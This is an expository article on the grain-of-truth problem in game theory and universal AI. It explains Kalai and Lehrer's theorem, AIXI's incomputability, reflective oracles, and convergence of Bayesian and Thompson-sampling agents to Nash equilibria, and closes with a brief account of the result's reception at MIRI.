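# Reflective Oracles and the Grain-of-Truth Result: Their Reception in Universal AI, Game Theory and Machine Learning

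## The grain-of-truth problem and how universal AI inherited it

The grain-of-truth problem is a question in game theory about players who learn about one another. A Bayesian player starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy the other players might be using. The player revises these probabilities as the game goes on and always makes the best move given the current probabilities. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what the others actually do. This condition is hard to meet because the others are Bayesian players too. They play best replies to their own priors, and a large set of strategies rarely contains the best replies to beliefs about that same set. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, introduced the condition and showed what follows when it holds. More than twenty years later, Leike, Taylor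 and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, claimed to have found a large set of strategies that meets it. They used reflective oracles, which are randomising devices that answer questions about programs that may query the same device. They came to the problem from universal AI, the theory of ideal agents that predict with a prior over all computable environments. The same difficulty had arisen there as soon as anyone tried to put two ideal agents in one world.

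### What Kalai and Lehrer proved

Kalai and Lehrer considered several players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows his own payoffs, discounts later ones, and plays a best response to his beliefs about the others' strategies. No player has to assume that the others are rational or already in equilibrium. If the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, the players eventually predict future play accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by switching strategy alone.

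Let $\mu$ be the true probability distribution over infinite histories of play, generated by the players' actual strategies, and let $\xi_i$ be the distribution that player $i$ expects. The theorem requires $\mu$ to be absolutely continuous with respect to each $\xi_i$, meaning that any event with probability zero under $\xi_i$ also has probability zero under $\mu$. If this holds and every player best-responds to his own beliefs, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is almost surely a time after which play is within $\varepsilon$ of the play of some $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. (In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating.) The guarantee covers only the actual course of the game, so beliefs about how an opponent would react to a move that nobody ever makes can stay wrong forever.

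The mechanism is easiest to see when the prior gives the truth some definite weight $w$. Then $\xi_i(x) \geq w\,\mu(x)$ for every finite history $x$, and a short calculation gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, \xi_i(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\big] \;\leq\; \ln \frac{1}{w}.$$

Each term on the left is the expected gap in round $t$ between the true probabilities of the next moves and the player's forecast, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The sum of these gaps over infinitely many rounds is finite, so they must shrink to zero. If the player initially gave the truth a probability of one in a thousand, the sum is at most about 6.9. Once the forecasts are nearly right, a best reply to the player's beliefs is nearly a best reply to the truth. When this holds for every player, they are in an approximate equilibrium.

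In a two-player version of the paper, Kalai and Lehrer used the condition that each player gives some positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy. Absolute continuity is looser. Suppose the opponent tosses a coin to decide the first move and cooperates from then on, while the prior contains only the two deterministic strategies "cooperate always" and "defect once, then cooperate". Neither is the true strategy, but together they cover everything that can happen, so absolute continuity holds.

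The condition is still demanding, and a prior can fail it even while giving every finite history positive probability. Suppose a player thinks the opponent cooperates with some fixed probability each round, and spreads his belief evenly over all values from 0 to 1. If the true value is 0.7, the long-run frequency of cooperation is certain to be exactly 0.7, but his prior gives that event probability zero. He will still learn to forecast the next move well, but the theorem does not cover him.

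The result also depends on the infinite horizon. Sandroni and Werlang showed in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that the same condition does not imply even approximate Nash play in repeated games with a long but finite horizon.

### A class that works, and how one strategy breaks it

The theorem assumes a grain of truth, which leaves open where such priors might come from. One would like a class of strategies that contains a best reply to any prior over the class. Each player could then hold a prior that gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually play.

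Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example using the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect every round. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1 point. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 points and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that a point next round is worth 0.9 of a point now. The class consists of "grim trigger" strategies $g_0, g_1, g_2, \ldots$ and $g_\infty$. A player using $g_t$ cooperates for the first $t$ rounds and then always defects, but if anyone defects earlier, the player starts defecting permanently in the next round. A player using $g_\infty$ cooperates until the other player defects.

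Whatever weights a player puts on these strategies, his best reply is another grim trigger. After any defection, every strategy in the class defects forever, so his best move is to defect too. Before any defection, he only has to decide how long to cooperate, and cooperating for $s$ rounds and then defecting is the strategy $g_s$.

The prior affects only the value of $s$. Cooperating for one more round, compared with defecting now, loses 1 point this round whatever the opponent does, and gains 3 points next round if the opponent is still cooperating then. So waiting is better when the probability that the opponent cooperates in both rounds exceeds $1/(3 \times 0.9)$, or about 0.37. A player who starts with a weight of 0.4 on $g_\infty$ never defects first, because that weight can only grow while cooperation lasts. Two Bayesian players with priors over this class both have a grain of truth.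 As Leike and colleagues point out, they either cooperate forever or, after some finite time, both defect forever.

Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, destroys the property, as Leike and colleagues note. An example shows why. A player assigns probability 0.8 to $g_0$, which always defects, and 0.2 to tit-for-tat. With the payoffs above, the best opening move is to defect, which yields about 13.7 expected discounted points with optimal play afterwards, against 13.2 for opening with cooperation. An opponent who also defects in the first round must be using $g_0$, so the player keeps defecting. An opponent who cooperates must be using tit-for-tat and will defect in the second round in response. The player should still cooperate from the second round on, which is worth 27 discounted points from there, against 10 for permanent defection.

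No strategy in the class prescribes this. A player using grim trigger would keep defecting after his first defection, and a player using tit-for-tat would not have defected in the first round. One can add the missing strategy to the class, but then players may hold beliefs about it too, and those beliefs have their own best replies. It isn't obvious that this process ever ends in a class one could put a prior on.

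The extreme choices of strategy class are easy but not very useful. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) observe in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that any Nash equilibrium gives a trivial solution, in which each player's class contains only that player's equilibrium strategy. The players then have nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best reply, but in a nontrivial infinite game it is uncountable, and no prior can give positive weight to every strategy in it. For classes between these extremes, research after 1993 produced mainly impossibility results, from John Nachbar and from Foster and Young in *Impossibility of predicting* (2001).

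### Universal induction and AIXI

Universal AI came to the same problem from the theory of prediction. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff asked how to predict a sequence of symbols knowing only that some program generates it, and he proposed averaging over all programs.

The programs here are probabilistic Turing machines, idealised programs that can also flip fair coins. Feed such a machine the sequence so far and it outputs each possible next symbol with a certain probability. Some machines run forever without producing an output, so the probabilities may add up to less than one. A probability assignment with this defect is a semimeasure: $\nu(x) \geq \sum_a \nu(xa)$, where $xa$ is the string $x$ followed by the symbol $a$. The universal mixture is the weighted average

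$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $\nu$. Simple hypotheses get more weight and none gets zero. It follows at once that $\xi(x) \geq w_\nu\,\nu(x)$ for every $\nu$ in the sum. The name for this property is dominance, and it is the inequality behind the error budget above. Solomonoff's mixture therefore contains a grain of truth for every computable source, and if the source has a 100-bit description, the total error is at most $100 \ln 2$, about 69.

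The drawback is that $\xi$ is not computable, and its degree of uncomputability matters. A number is computable if a program can approximate it to any requested precision. It is lower semicomputable if a program can produce a rising series of lower bounds that converges to it. An example is the probability that a coin-flipping program outputs 1. One can run the program for longer and on more coin sequences, tracking the total probability of the sequences on which it has output 1 so far. This total never falls, but nobody can tell how much further it will rise. The universal mixture is also lower semicomputable. A number is limit-computable if a program's successive answers converge to it, even if they rise and fall along the way and give no indication of how close the current answer is. The mixture's forecast for the next symbol is limit-computable, since it is a ratio of two lower semicomputable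 numbers.

Marcus Hutter extended the scheme from prediction to action. His agent, AIXI, takes an action $a_k$ in each cycle $k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, up to the end of its life in cycle $m$. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, gives the definition in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

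The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over all programs $q$ that, on a universal machine $U$, would have turned the agent's actions into the observations and rewards in question. Each program's weight halves with every extra bit of its length $\ell(q)$. The bracket contains the reward still to come. The sums that alternate with the maxima average over what the environment might do, and the maxima pick the best action at each later step. AIXI is thus a Bayesian agent whose prior covers every computable environment.

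### Why two AIXI agents do not fit in each other's models

AIXI's guarantees rest on the assumption that its prior includes the true environment. This assumption is mild when the environment is a maze or a computable opponent, but it fails when the environment contains a second AIXI, because AIXI is not computable.

Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves by contradiction that no program can compute AIXI's actions. Suppose some program did. Then one could write a computable environment $\mu$ that runs this program alongside the agent. It gives no reward as long as the agent follows the program's output, and after the first departure it gives the full reward of 1 in every round. Since $\mu$ is computable, it has some weight $w(\mu) > 0$ in the mixture. In $\mu$, AIXI receives no reward while it follows the program, so the value it expects from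 continuing eventually falls below $w(\mu)$. But departing has an expected value of at least $w(\mu)$, because the mixture gives at least that much weight to an environment that would reward it in full. AIXI by definition takes the action with the higher expected value, so it eventually departs from the program's output, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI's actions.

AIXI's prior also covers lower semicomputable environments, but this does not make room for a second AIXI. If the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to one, lower bounds on all but one of them give an upper bound on the remaining one, so a lower semicomputable environment that always produces a next percept is computable. Because AIXI is incomputable, an environment in which agent A observes the moves of an AIXI opponent B is not among A's hypotheses, and by symmetry neither is A among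 B's.

AIXI is less computable than the environments in its hypothesis class, and how much less depends on whether it must be exactly optimal. Hutter described its actions as limit-computable for a fixed finite lifetime. Leike later showed that the exactly optimal agent is not limit-computable in general, while agents within any $\varepsilon$ of optimal can be. When the estimated values of two actions converge to the same number, their ranking may keep switching forever, so the exactly optimal agent's choice may never settle. An $\varepsilon$-optimal agent avoids this problem because it can ignore small differences in value.

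Enlarging or shrinking the class of hypotheses does not close the gap. If the agent has a prior over a larger class that includes AIXI, the best reply to that prior will typically need more computing power than the members of that class have. The same problem arises with a smaller class. Hutter's scaled-down agent AIXI$tl$ does better than any agent limited to $t$ computation steps per cycle and a program length of $l$, but Hutter reports that its own computation time is of the order $t \cdot 2^l$, far above the limit on its rivals. As in the tit-for-tat example, the agent falls outside its own class of hypotheses, here because it needs too much computing power.

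Two AIXI agents might still play well against each other. Hutter allowed that both might learn the game and improve towards equilibrium. They might even settle into a routine simple enough for a computable hypothesis to predict. But they lose the guarantee of good play, because theorems that assume the truth is in the prior no longer apply.

Hutter, whose own AIXI theory had this problem, included it as question 5j in his 2009 list of open problems, under the name "grain of truth problem". He asked whether there are interesting classes of environments that contain their own Bayes-optimal agent, or a time-bounded version of it. He also asked whether two AIXI agents in a zero-sum game converge to optimal minimax play, in which each player secures the best result possible against a perfect opponent. More generally, he asked whether AIXI agents do well among other agents. He ranked the question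 first on the list for importance and third for difficulty. He considered it the most important fundamental problem in game theory and multi-agent systems, and wrote that a satisfactory solution "should be worth a Nobel prize or Turing award".

The problem also became broader when it moved from economics to universal AI. Kalai and Lehrer's players know the game and play it repeatedly, while an AIXI agent knows neither the game nor its opponents and has one long interaction that need never repeat. Wyeth and colleagues separate these cases by defining a weak and a strong form of the grain-of-truth property. They take a class of strategies $\mathcal{P}$ and a class of games $\mathcal{G}$, and call the game together with all the other players' strategies the player's subjective environment. In the weak form, every subjective environment that can arise from $\mathcal{P}$ and $\mathcal{G}$ is absolutely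 continuous with respect to the player's beliefs, and some Bayes-optimal strategy for those beliefs is in $\mathcal{P}$. Convergence in a known repeated game requires this form. In the strong form, each such environment must be one of the hypotheses in the player's mixture, with its own positive weight. For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues need a variant of the strong form. The grim triggers satisfy the strong form, but only for a single game that both players know in advance.

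## How reflective oracles let Bayesian agents model one another

AIXI needs more computing power than its hypotheses have, and theorists often describe such extra power as an oracle, an imaginary device that a program can consult while it runs. A halting oracle, for example, tells whether any given ordinary program ever stops. It would let an agent predict all ordinary programs, but the agent would then be a program with a halting oracle, and halting oracles can't answer questions about programs of that kind. If they could, as MIRI explained in *New paper* (2016), a second program could use its own oracle to find out what the first one predicts, and then do the opposite. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit organisation in Berkeley where much of this work began.)

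A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may query the same oracle. Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI developed the concept from ideas of Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defined these oracles, proved that they exist and applied them to one-shot games.

### What the oracle must answer

A query consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. It asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. The program may flip coins and may itself query the oracle $O$, so its output probabilities depend on $O$. Write $\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x)$ for the probability that it outputs 1, and $\lambda_T^O(0 \mid x)$ for the probability that it outputs 0. The oracle is reflective if, for every query,

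$$\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O \text{ answers } 1, \qquad\quad \lambda_T^O(0 \mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O \text{ answers } 0.$$

If $T$ always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the second condition applies exactly when the probability of a 1 is below $p$. The oracle must then answer correctly whenever that probability differs from $p$. If it equals $p$, the oracle may answer 0, answer 1, or choose at random with any bias. Repeated calls are independent, so a list of probabilities, one for each query, describes an oracle completely.

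The oracle's answers are less constrained for programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and never stops with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5. In the gap between them it may give either answer, which in effect determines how much of the missing 0.2 counts as a 1. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter version, the step reflective oracle, which has a single crossover point for each program and input. It always answers 1 below that point and 0 above it, and may randomise only at the point itself. The definition that Leike and colleagues used in 2016 allows any pattern of answers within the gap.

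This freedom also makes reflective oracles weaker than they look, because they can't be relied on to decide whether a program stops. Suppose we ask an oracle about a second program that runs the original one and outputs 1 if it finishes. If the original program stops, the oracle must answer 1 for any threshold below 1. But if it never stops, the oracle may still answer 1, so that answer doesn't show whether the program stops. Leike and colleagues proved that no way of querying can decide halting with every reflective oracle.

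### A program that does the opposite

The obvious way to attack such an oracle is to write a program that asks about itself and then defies the answer. Let $T$ query whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and output 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. (A standard theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that programs can refer to their own source code in this way.)

Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. Then $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were below 1/2, $T$ would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, making $q$ equal to 1. If $q$ were above 1/2, $T$ would output 1 less than half the time, and $q$ would have to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so every reflective oracle must answer this query with $q = 1/2$. This value is consistent because $T$ then outputs 1 exactly half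 the time, and the oracle may randomise when the true probability equals the threshold.

The value 1/2 comes from the threshold in the program. If $T$ queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.9 instead, the same reasoning shows that the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.1, so $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.9. The oracle remains correct about the probabilities of a program's outputs even when the program prevents it from predicting the individual outputs.

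### Matching pennies between two programs

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a point if the choices match, and the second wins a point if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues imagine both players as programs with unlimited computing power, each knowing the other's source code. If both are deterministic, they can't both predict correctly, because the first would then match the second's choice while the second chose the opposite of the first's. The programs also can't each run the other to see what it does, because the first would run the second, which would run the first, and neither would ever finish.

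With a reflective oracle each program needs only one query. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the probabilities that programs 1 and 2 play heads. Program 1 describes a small comparison program $E_1$, which runs program 2 to find what heads and tails would each earn, and outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(u(\text{heads}) - u(\text{tails}) + 1\big).$$

Heads earns program 1 an average of $s_2$ points and tails earns it $1 - s_2$, so $E_1$ outputs 1 with probability $s_2$. Program 1 queries the oracle on whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is 1 and tails if it is 0. Program 2 does the same with its own comparison program $E_2$, which outputs 1 with probability $1 - s_1$ because program 2 scores when the two choices differ.

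Suppose $s_2$ is greater than 1/2. Then the oracle must make program 1 play heads every time, so $s_1 = 1$. But then $E_2$ never outputs 1, so the oracle must make program 2 play tails, and $s_2 = 0$, a contradiction. If $s_2$ is less than 1/2, the same steps give $s_1 = 0$ and $s_2 = 1$, which is also a contradiction. So $s_2$ must be 1/2. This requires $s_1 = 1/2$, since otherwise the oracle would make $s_2$ equal 0 or 1. Both programs play heads half the time, which is the only Nash equilibrium of the game.

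All the randomness here comes from the oracle's answers, since neither program flips coins. There is also no infinite loop, because running $E_1$ means running program 2, which only makes one oracle query about $E_2$. That query can be answered without running $E_2$.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that this works for any one-shot game with finitely many players and actions. When the players choose by such queries, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers those queries reflectively. Every Nash equilibrium also results from some reflective oracle. Suppose two players each earn a point when their pennies match. Under some reflective oracles both play heads, under others both play tails, and under others both flip fair coins. The players always agree on which equilibrium they are in because they use the same oracle.

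### Why a reflective oracle exists

These examples involve one or two queries, but a reflective oracle has to be consistent for all programs at once. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point argument to prove that such an oracle exists.

Imagine an infinite table. For each query, one entry gives the probability that the oracle answers 1. For each program, another entry gives the probability that the program outputs 1, and a program partway through its run counts as a separate program. Most ways of filling in the table are inconsistent, so one defines a revision step:

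- The new oracle entry for a query is 1 if the program's old entry is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. If they are equal, any number from 0 to 1 will do.
- The new entry for a program follows from its next step of computation. If the program stops, the entry is its output. If it flips a coin, the entry is the average of the old entries for the two states that may follow. If it queries the oracle, the average uses the old oracle entry as the weight. Any other step just copies the old entry of the state it leads to.

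A table of answer probabilities describes a reflective oracle if it is a permitted revision of itself. A program that asks the oracle what it will output and then does the opposite shows why such a table should exist. If the oracle currently answers 1 with probability $q$, the required answer is 1 for $q$ below 1/2 and 0 for $q$ above it. A graph of the required answer against $q$ therefore jumps over the diagonal, where the two are equal. Allowing any probability of answering 1 when the program is equally likely to output 0 or 1 fills the jump with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

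Kakutani's fixed-point theorem generalises this picture, and Fallenstein and colleagues used a version for infinitely many dimensions. The theorem requires the possible tables to form a compact convex set, which they do because every entry lies between 0 and 1. It also requires the permitted revisions of a table to form a nonempty convex set, and limits of permitted revisions to be permitted themselves. The set of permitted revisions is convex because the oracle can randomise. If the oracle could answer only 0 or 1 when the probabilities are equal, the set would include both answers but none of the values between them.

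The argument also covers programs that never stop. If a program stays in the same state forever, the revision step only requires its entry to equal itself, so any value is consistent.

The proof gives no way to find the oracle, although Leike and colleagues later constructed one that is limit-computable. A more direct method works for finite sets of queries whose programs query the oracle only about one another, and only a bounded number of times. Fallenstein and colleagues turn such a set into an ordinary game in which each query has a player, and the player's mixed strategy is the probability that the oracle answers 1. Additional players copy these strategies so that a program gets independent answers when it asks the same question several times. Any algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium of this game also finds the oracle's answers. Reflective oracles therefore yield Nash equilibria and,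 at least for these finite sets, can also be derived from them.

### A predictor that can predict itself

One-shot games involve no learning. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) uses the oracle to build a version of Solomonoff's universal predictor whose hypotheses can include the predictor itself.

The predictor needs a forecast of the next bit from every hypothesis, including programs that might run forever. A halting oracle would again make the predictor more powerful than anything it could predict. The three authors considered an oracle that returns a program's output if there is one and otherwise an arbitrary 0 or 1. This fails because a program can query the oracle about its own output and then return the opposite.

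A reflective oracle solves the problem because it lets us replace each program $M$ with a program $N$ that stops with probability one. $N$ first flips a fair coin. On heads, it queries the oracle on whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5, and returns the answer. On tails, it makes the same query but uses the answer only to move the threshold, to 0.75 if the answer was 1 and to 0.25 if it was 0. It then repeats these steps with the new threshold, halving the size of the move each time.

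Suppose the oracle's answers about $M$ switch from 1 to 0 at 0.7. The answers along the search are 1 at 0.5, 0 at 0.75, 1 at 0.625 and 1 at 0.6875, which are the first four binary digits of 0.7. $N$ returns the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8 and so on, so it returns 1 with probability exactly 0.7. $N$ therefore turns the oracle's yes-or-no answers into a proper probability, and it outputs each bit at least as often as $M$ does.

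To predict the bit after a string $x$, the reflective predictor draws one of these completed programs according to its prior. It computes the probability that the program would have produced $x$, keeps the program with that probability, and otherwise starts again. Once it keeps a program, it outputs that program's next bit. The chance that a given program is the one kept is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to $x$, as Bayes' rule requires.

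The predictor runs on a machine with access to the oracle, so other programs with that access can call it as a subroutine. One such program always outputs the bit that the predictor considers less likely. The predictor still converges to the right probabilities, as it does for every program with access to the oracle, and here the right probability for each bit is 1/2.

Fallenstein and colleagues defined a reflective version of AIXI in the same way, and argued that several such agents would play roughly a Nash equilibrium once they had learned that they shared a world. They also stated the main limitation, which is that "the real world doesn't contain reflective oracles!" Real predictors will be uncertain about mathematical facts, including what other predictors will compute, but the reflective versions are defined without this uncertainty.

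### How the class comes to contain its own best replies

Leike and colleagues proved what the 2015 work on AIXI had stated without proof, and used it to derive their grain-of-truth result. They fix one reflective oracle $O$, shared by all agents and environments, and proceed in four steps.

The first is completion, which uses the binary search above to turn the output probabilities $\lambda_T^O$ of every program $T$ with access to $O$ into a proper probability measure $\bar\lambda_T^O$. If the search gives different results on different runs because the oracle randomises, completion uses their average. Completion can only add probability, so $\bar\lambda_T^O(x) \geq \lambda_T^O(x)$ for every string $x$. It is also consistent across programs, since a program that simulates $T$ and one that queries the oracle about $T$ both rely on the same $O$.

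Next comes the reflective class. Listing all programs with access to the oracle as $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ gives

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{refl}}^O = \{\bar\lambda_{T_1}^O,\ \bar\lambda_{T_2}^O,\ \ldots\}.$$

Each member of the class is an environment that assigns probabilities to the next percept, given the history and the agent's latest action. The class contains every computable environment, because a program need not use its oracle. It is countable, so a prior can give positive weight to every member.

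The third step puts the Bayesian mixture over the class into the class. Let $w(\nu)$ be the prior weight of environment $\nu$, and write $h$ for the history before round $t$. A program can add up the weighted forecasts one environment after another, which gives a forecast $\xi$ whose probabilities may sum to less than one. Since a program with the oracle can produce $\xi$, the oracle completes it to a measure $\bar\xi$, and $\bar\xi$ is on the list. The weights in round $t$ are the posterior weights $w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{<t})/\bar\xi(e_{<t})$, where $e_{<t}$ stands for the percepts so far and the notation leaves out the actions. This formula uses $\bar\xi$ only for the shorter history, so the definition isn't circular. Because completion only adds probability,

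$$\bar\xi(e_{1:t}) \;\geq\; \bar\xi(e_{<t}) \sum_\nu \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{<t})}{\bar\xi(e_{<t})}\,\nu(e_t \mid h a_t) \;=\; \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}) \;\geq\; w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}).$$

This is the dominance property of Solomonoff's mixture, but now the mixture is one of its own hypotheses.

The last step shows that each environment in the class has an optimal policy that is also computable with the oracle. Given two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, a program can calculate the value of each to any precision by looking far enough ahead, because discounting limits how much distant rewards can add. But picking the larger value can fail when the two are equal, which is the problem that kept the exactly optimal AIXI from choosing an action.

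The solution is the query from matching pennies. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, one constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V^*(\alpha) - V^*(\beta) + 1\big)$$

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2. The program can hit this probability exactly, even though it only ever has approximations. It draws a random number digit by digit, refines its estimate at the same time, and stops once it is clear which of the two is larger. If $\alpha$ is worth 0.8 and $\beta$ is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle must answer 1 and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2, and the oracle may give either answer or randomise. Either action is then optimal. With more than two actions, the agent compares each new action with the best one so far.

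Together these steps show that if a program can approximate the weights of a prior over the class from below, some Bayes-optimal policy for that prior is itself a program with access to $O$. A computable game played with such agents is therefore another environment in the class, and the prior gives it positive weight. AIXI needed more computing power than its hypotheses partly because some programs never produce an output and partly because of ties between actions. Here the oracle solves both problems, and every hypothesis may use the same oracle.

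The policies sometimes have to be random. Every environment has a deterministic optimal policy, but Leike and colleagues note that programs with the oracle typically can't compute it. Randomness is useful in matching pennies, because a deterministic player loses to an opponent that can predict its moves.

### Players who know one another's strategies

In the simplest application, the players know both the game and everyone's strategies. Leike and colleagues stated that any game a program with the oracle can run has a set of strategies, one for each player, each optimal given the others, and that programs with the oracle can compute them. Leike proved this in his thesis.

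Each player's best reply depends on the other players' best replies, but this does not make the definition circular. The previous steps give a mechanical procedure that takes descriptions of the game and of all the players' programs and returns a best reply for player $i$. Using Kleene's theorem, we can write programs $T_1', \ldots, T_n'$ that each run this procedure on the descriptions of all $n$ programs. Each program always stops, because it computes its move by querying the oracle, without needing another program to finish first.

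The resulting equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that each player's strategy would also be optimal after moves that nobody actually makes. In repeated matching pennies, the only such equilibrium has both players choosing heads with probability 1/2 in every round.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem covers players who know the game but have to learn each other's strategies. Leike and colleagues thought it immediately implied that Bayesian players with priors over the reflective class approach equilibrium in a known repeated game, but the result needed a proof, which Wyeth and colleagues later supplied.

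### Why Bayesian players can fail in an unknown game

If the players don't know the game either, a grain of truth is no longer enough. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian agents who play matching pennies forever without knowing the payoffs, or even that there is another player.

Suppose that in repeated matching pennies, agent 1 keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while agent 2 always plays heads. Agent 1 wins when the pennies match, so its average reward is 2/3 and agent 2's is 1/3. Agent 1 could win every round by always playing heads, and agent 2 could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads in step with agent 1. Their play is far from any equilibrium, yet each agent's behaviour is Bayes-optimal for some prior over the reflective class.

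Leike and colleagues call these priors dogmatic. A dogmatic prior gives high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from a particular policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. Such a hypothesis can make the same predictions as the rest of the mixture for as long as the agent follows the policy. Suppose agent 2 gives it a weight of 0.9. Departing from "always heads" is then worth at most 0.1 to the agent, even if the rest of the mixture predicts the maximum reward forever. Following the policy is worth about 1/3 if the agent is patient, so it never departs. All its evidence therefore fits the hypothesis and the rest of the mixture equally well, and the weight stays at 0.9.

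The agents' forecasts of what they actually see are sound. Both priors give the true environment positive weight, and each agent correctly learns how much reward its own policy brings. The failure depends on the class containing environments that punish a single wrong move forever. Matching pennies never does this, so an agent that knew it was playing that game could not hold such a prior. Leike and colleagues concluded that, in unknown games, no meaningful convergence result holds for Bayesian agents without further assumptions about their priors.

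### Thompson sampling and what "converge" means

Thompson sampling avoids the trap by exploring more. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs and follows the optimal policy for that environment for a while. Then it updates its beliefs on what it has seen and draws again. An agent with a weight of 0.9 on the threatening hypothesis would draw some other environment one time in ten. Eventually it would try a different move, and the next reward would refute the threat.

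If the threat were real, the agent would lose everything. The optimality criterion that Leike and colleagues use doesn't penalise this. It asks for the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value still attainable after its actual history to shrink to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\big] \to 0.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\mu$ the true environment and $h_t$ the history up to round $t$. After an irreversible disaster, all policies are equally bad, so the gap is zero.

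Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter had already proved in a companion paper that Thompson sampling meets this criterion for a single agent in any countable class of environments. The result extends to many agents because Thompson sampling over the reflective class is itself computable with the oracle, as Leike proved in his thesis. If all players use it, each player's subjective environment, made up of the game and the other players, therefore belongs to the reflective class, and the single-agent theorem applies to every player separately.

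The theorem is that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that a player's strategy is an $\varepsilon$-best response tends to 1 as the game goes on. This follows from the shrinking expected gap. If the expected gap in some round is 0.001, the probability of a gap of 0.05 or more is at most $0.001/0.05$, or 2%. With finitely many players, the probability that they all play $\varepsilon$-best responses at once, and so are in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, also tends to 1. The result holds even if the players discount the future differently and draw new hypotheses at different times.

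In matching pennies, each agent could secure an average reward of 1/2 by flipping a coin. An agent within $\varepsilon$ of its best response therefore expects at least $1/2 - \varepsilon$. The two rewards always add up to 1, so neither agent can expect more than $1/2 + \varepsilon$. Both must randomise nearly evenly most of the time, because the opponent could exploit a clear bias.

This convergence is weaker than Kalai and Lehrer's, in which there is almost surely a time after which play stays close to equilibrium. Here the probability of a lapse from near-equilibrium play in round $t$ goes to zero as $t$ grows, but lapses may never end. If a player lapsed in round $t$ with probability $1/t$, independently of other rounds, lapses would become rarer but still occur infinitely often. The theorem also gives no indication of how long the players need or which equilibrium they will approach.

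The learning agents' strategies need not be subgame perfect, unlike those of fully informed players. Like Kalai and Lehrer's players, the agents can keep wrong beliefs about moves that nobody makes. If two agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma settle into cooperation, they may see too few defections to learn what would follow a long series of them, and their strategies for that case may be poor. Each agent's strategy is nearly optimal after the actual history, but after other histories it may prescribe a punishment that lowers the agent's own payoff and that the agent would have no good reason to carry out. Leike and colleagues regard this limit as unavoidable when the environment is unknown, because agents cannot learn about parts of it that they never interact with.

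## Who took up the result between 2015 and 2026

Researchers at MIRI presented reflective oracles at two conferences in 2015, and the grain-of-truth paper followed at a third in 2016. Two of its three authors next published on the problem nine years later. Most of the known work that relies on the result comes from its original authors or people close to them. This work is in universal AI and agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies idealised reasoners mathematically. The main exception is a Google-led paper from November 2025. The problem came from game theory, but there is little sign that game theorists have used the solution.

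### How MIRI presented the result

MIRI announced the first two papers in *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (April 2015). In one of them, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano objected that classical game theory treats players as special, when in the real world they are "no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds". They wanted an agent to be able to reason about other players as it reasons about the rest of its environment. Fallenstein and colleagues took this argument to LORI, a workshop on logic, rationality and interaction held in Taipei in October 2015. Their paper in the proceedings was five pages long, but they had already posted a longer version online.

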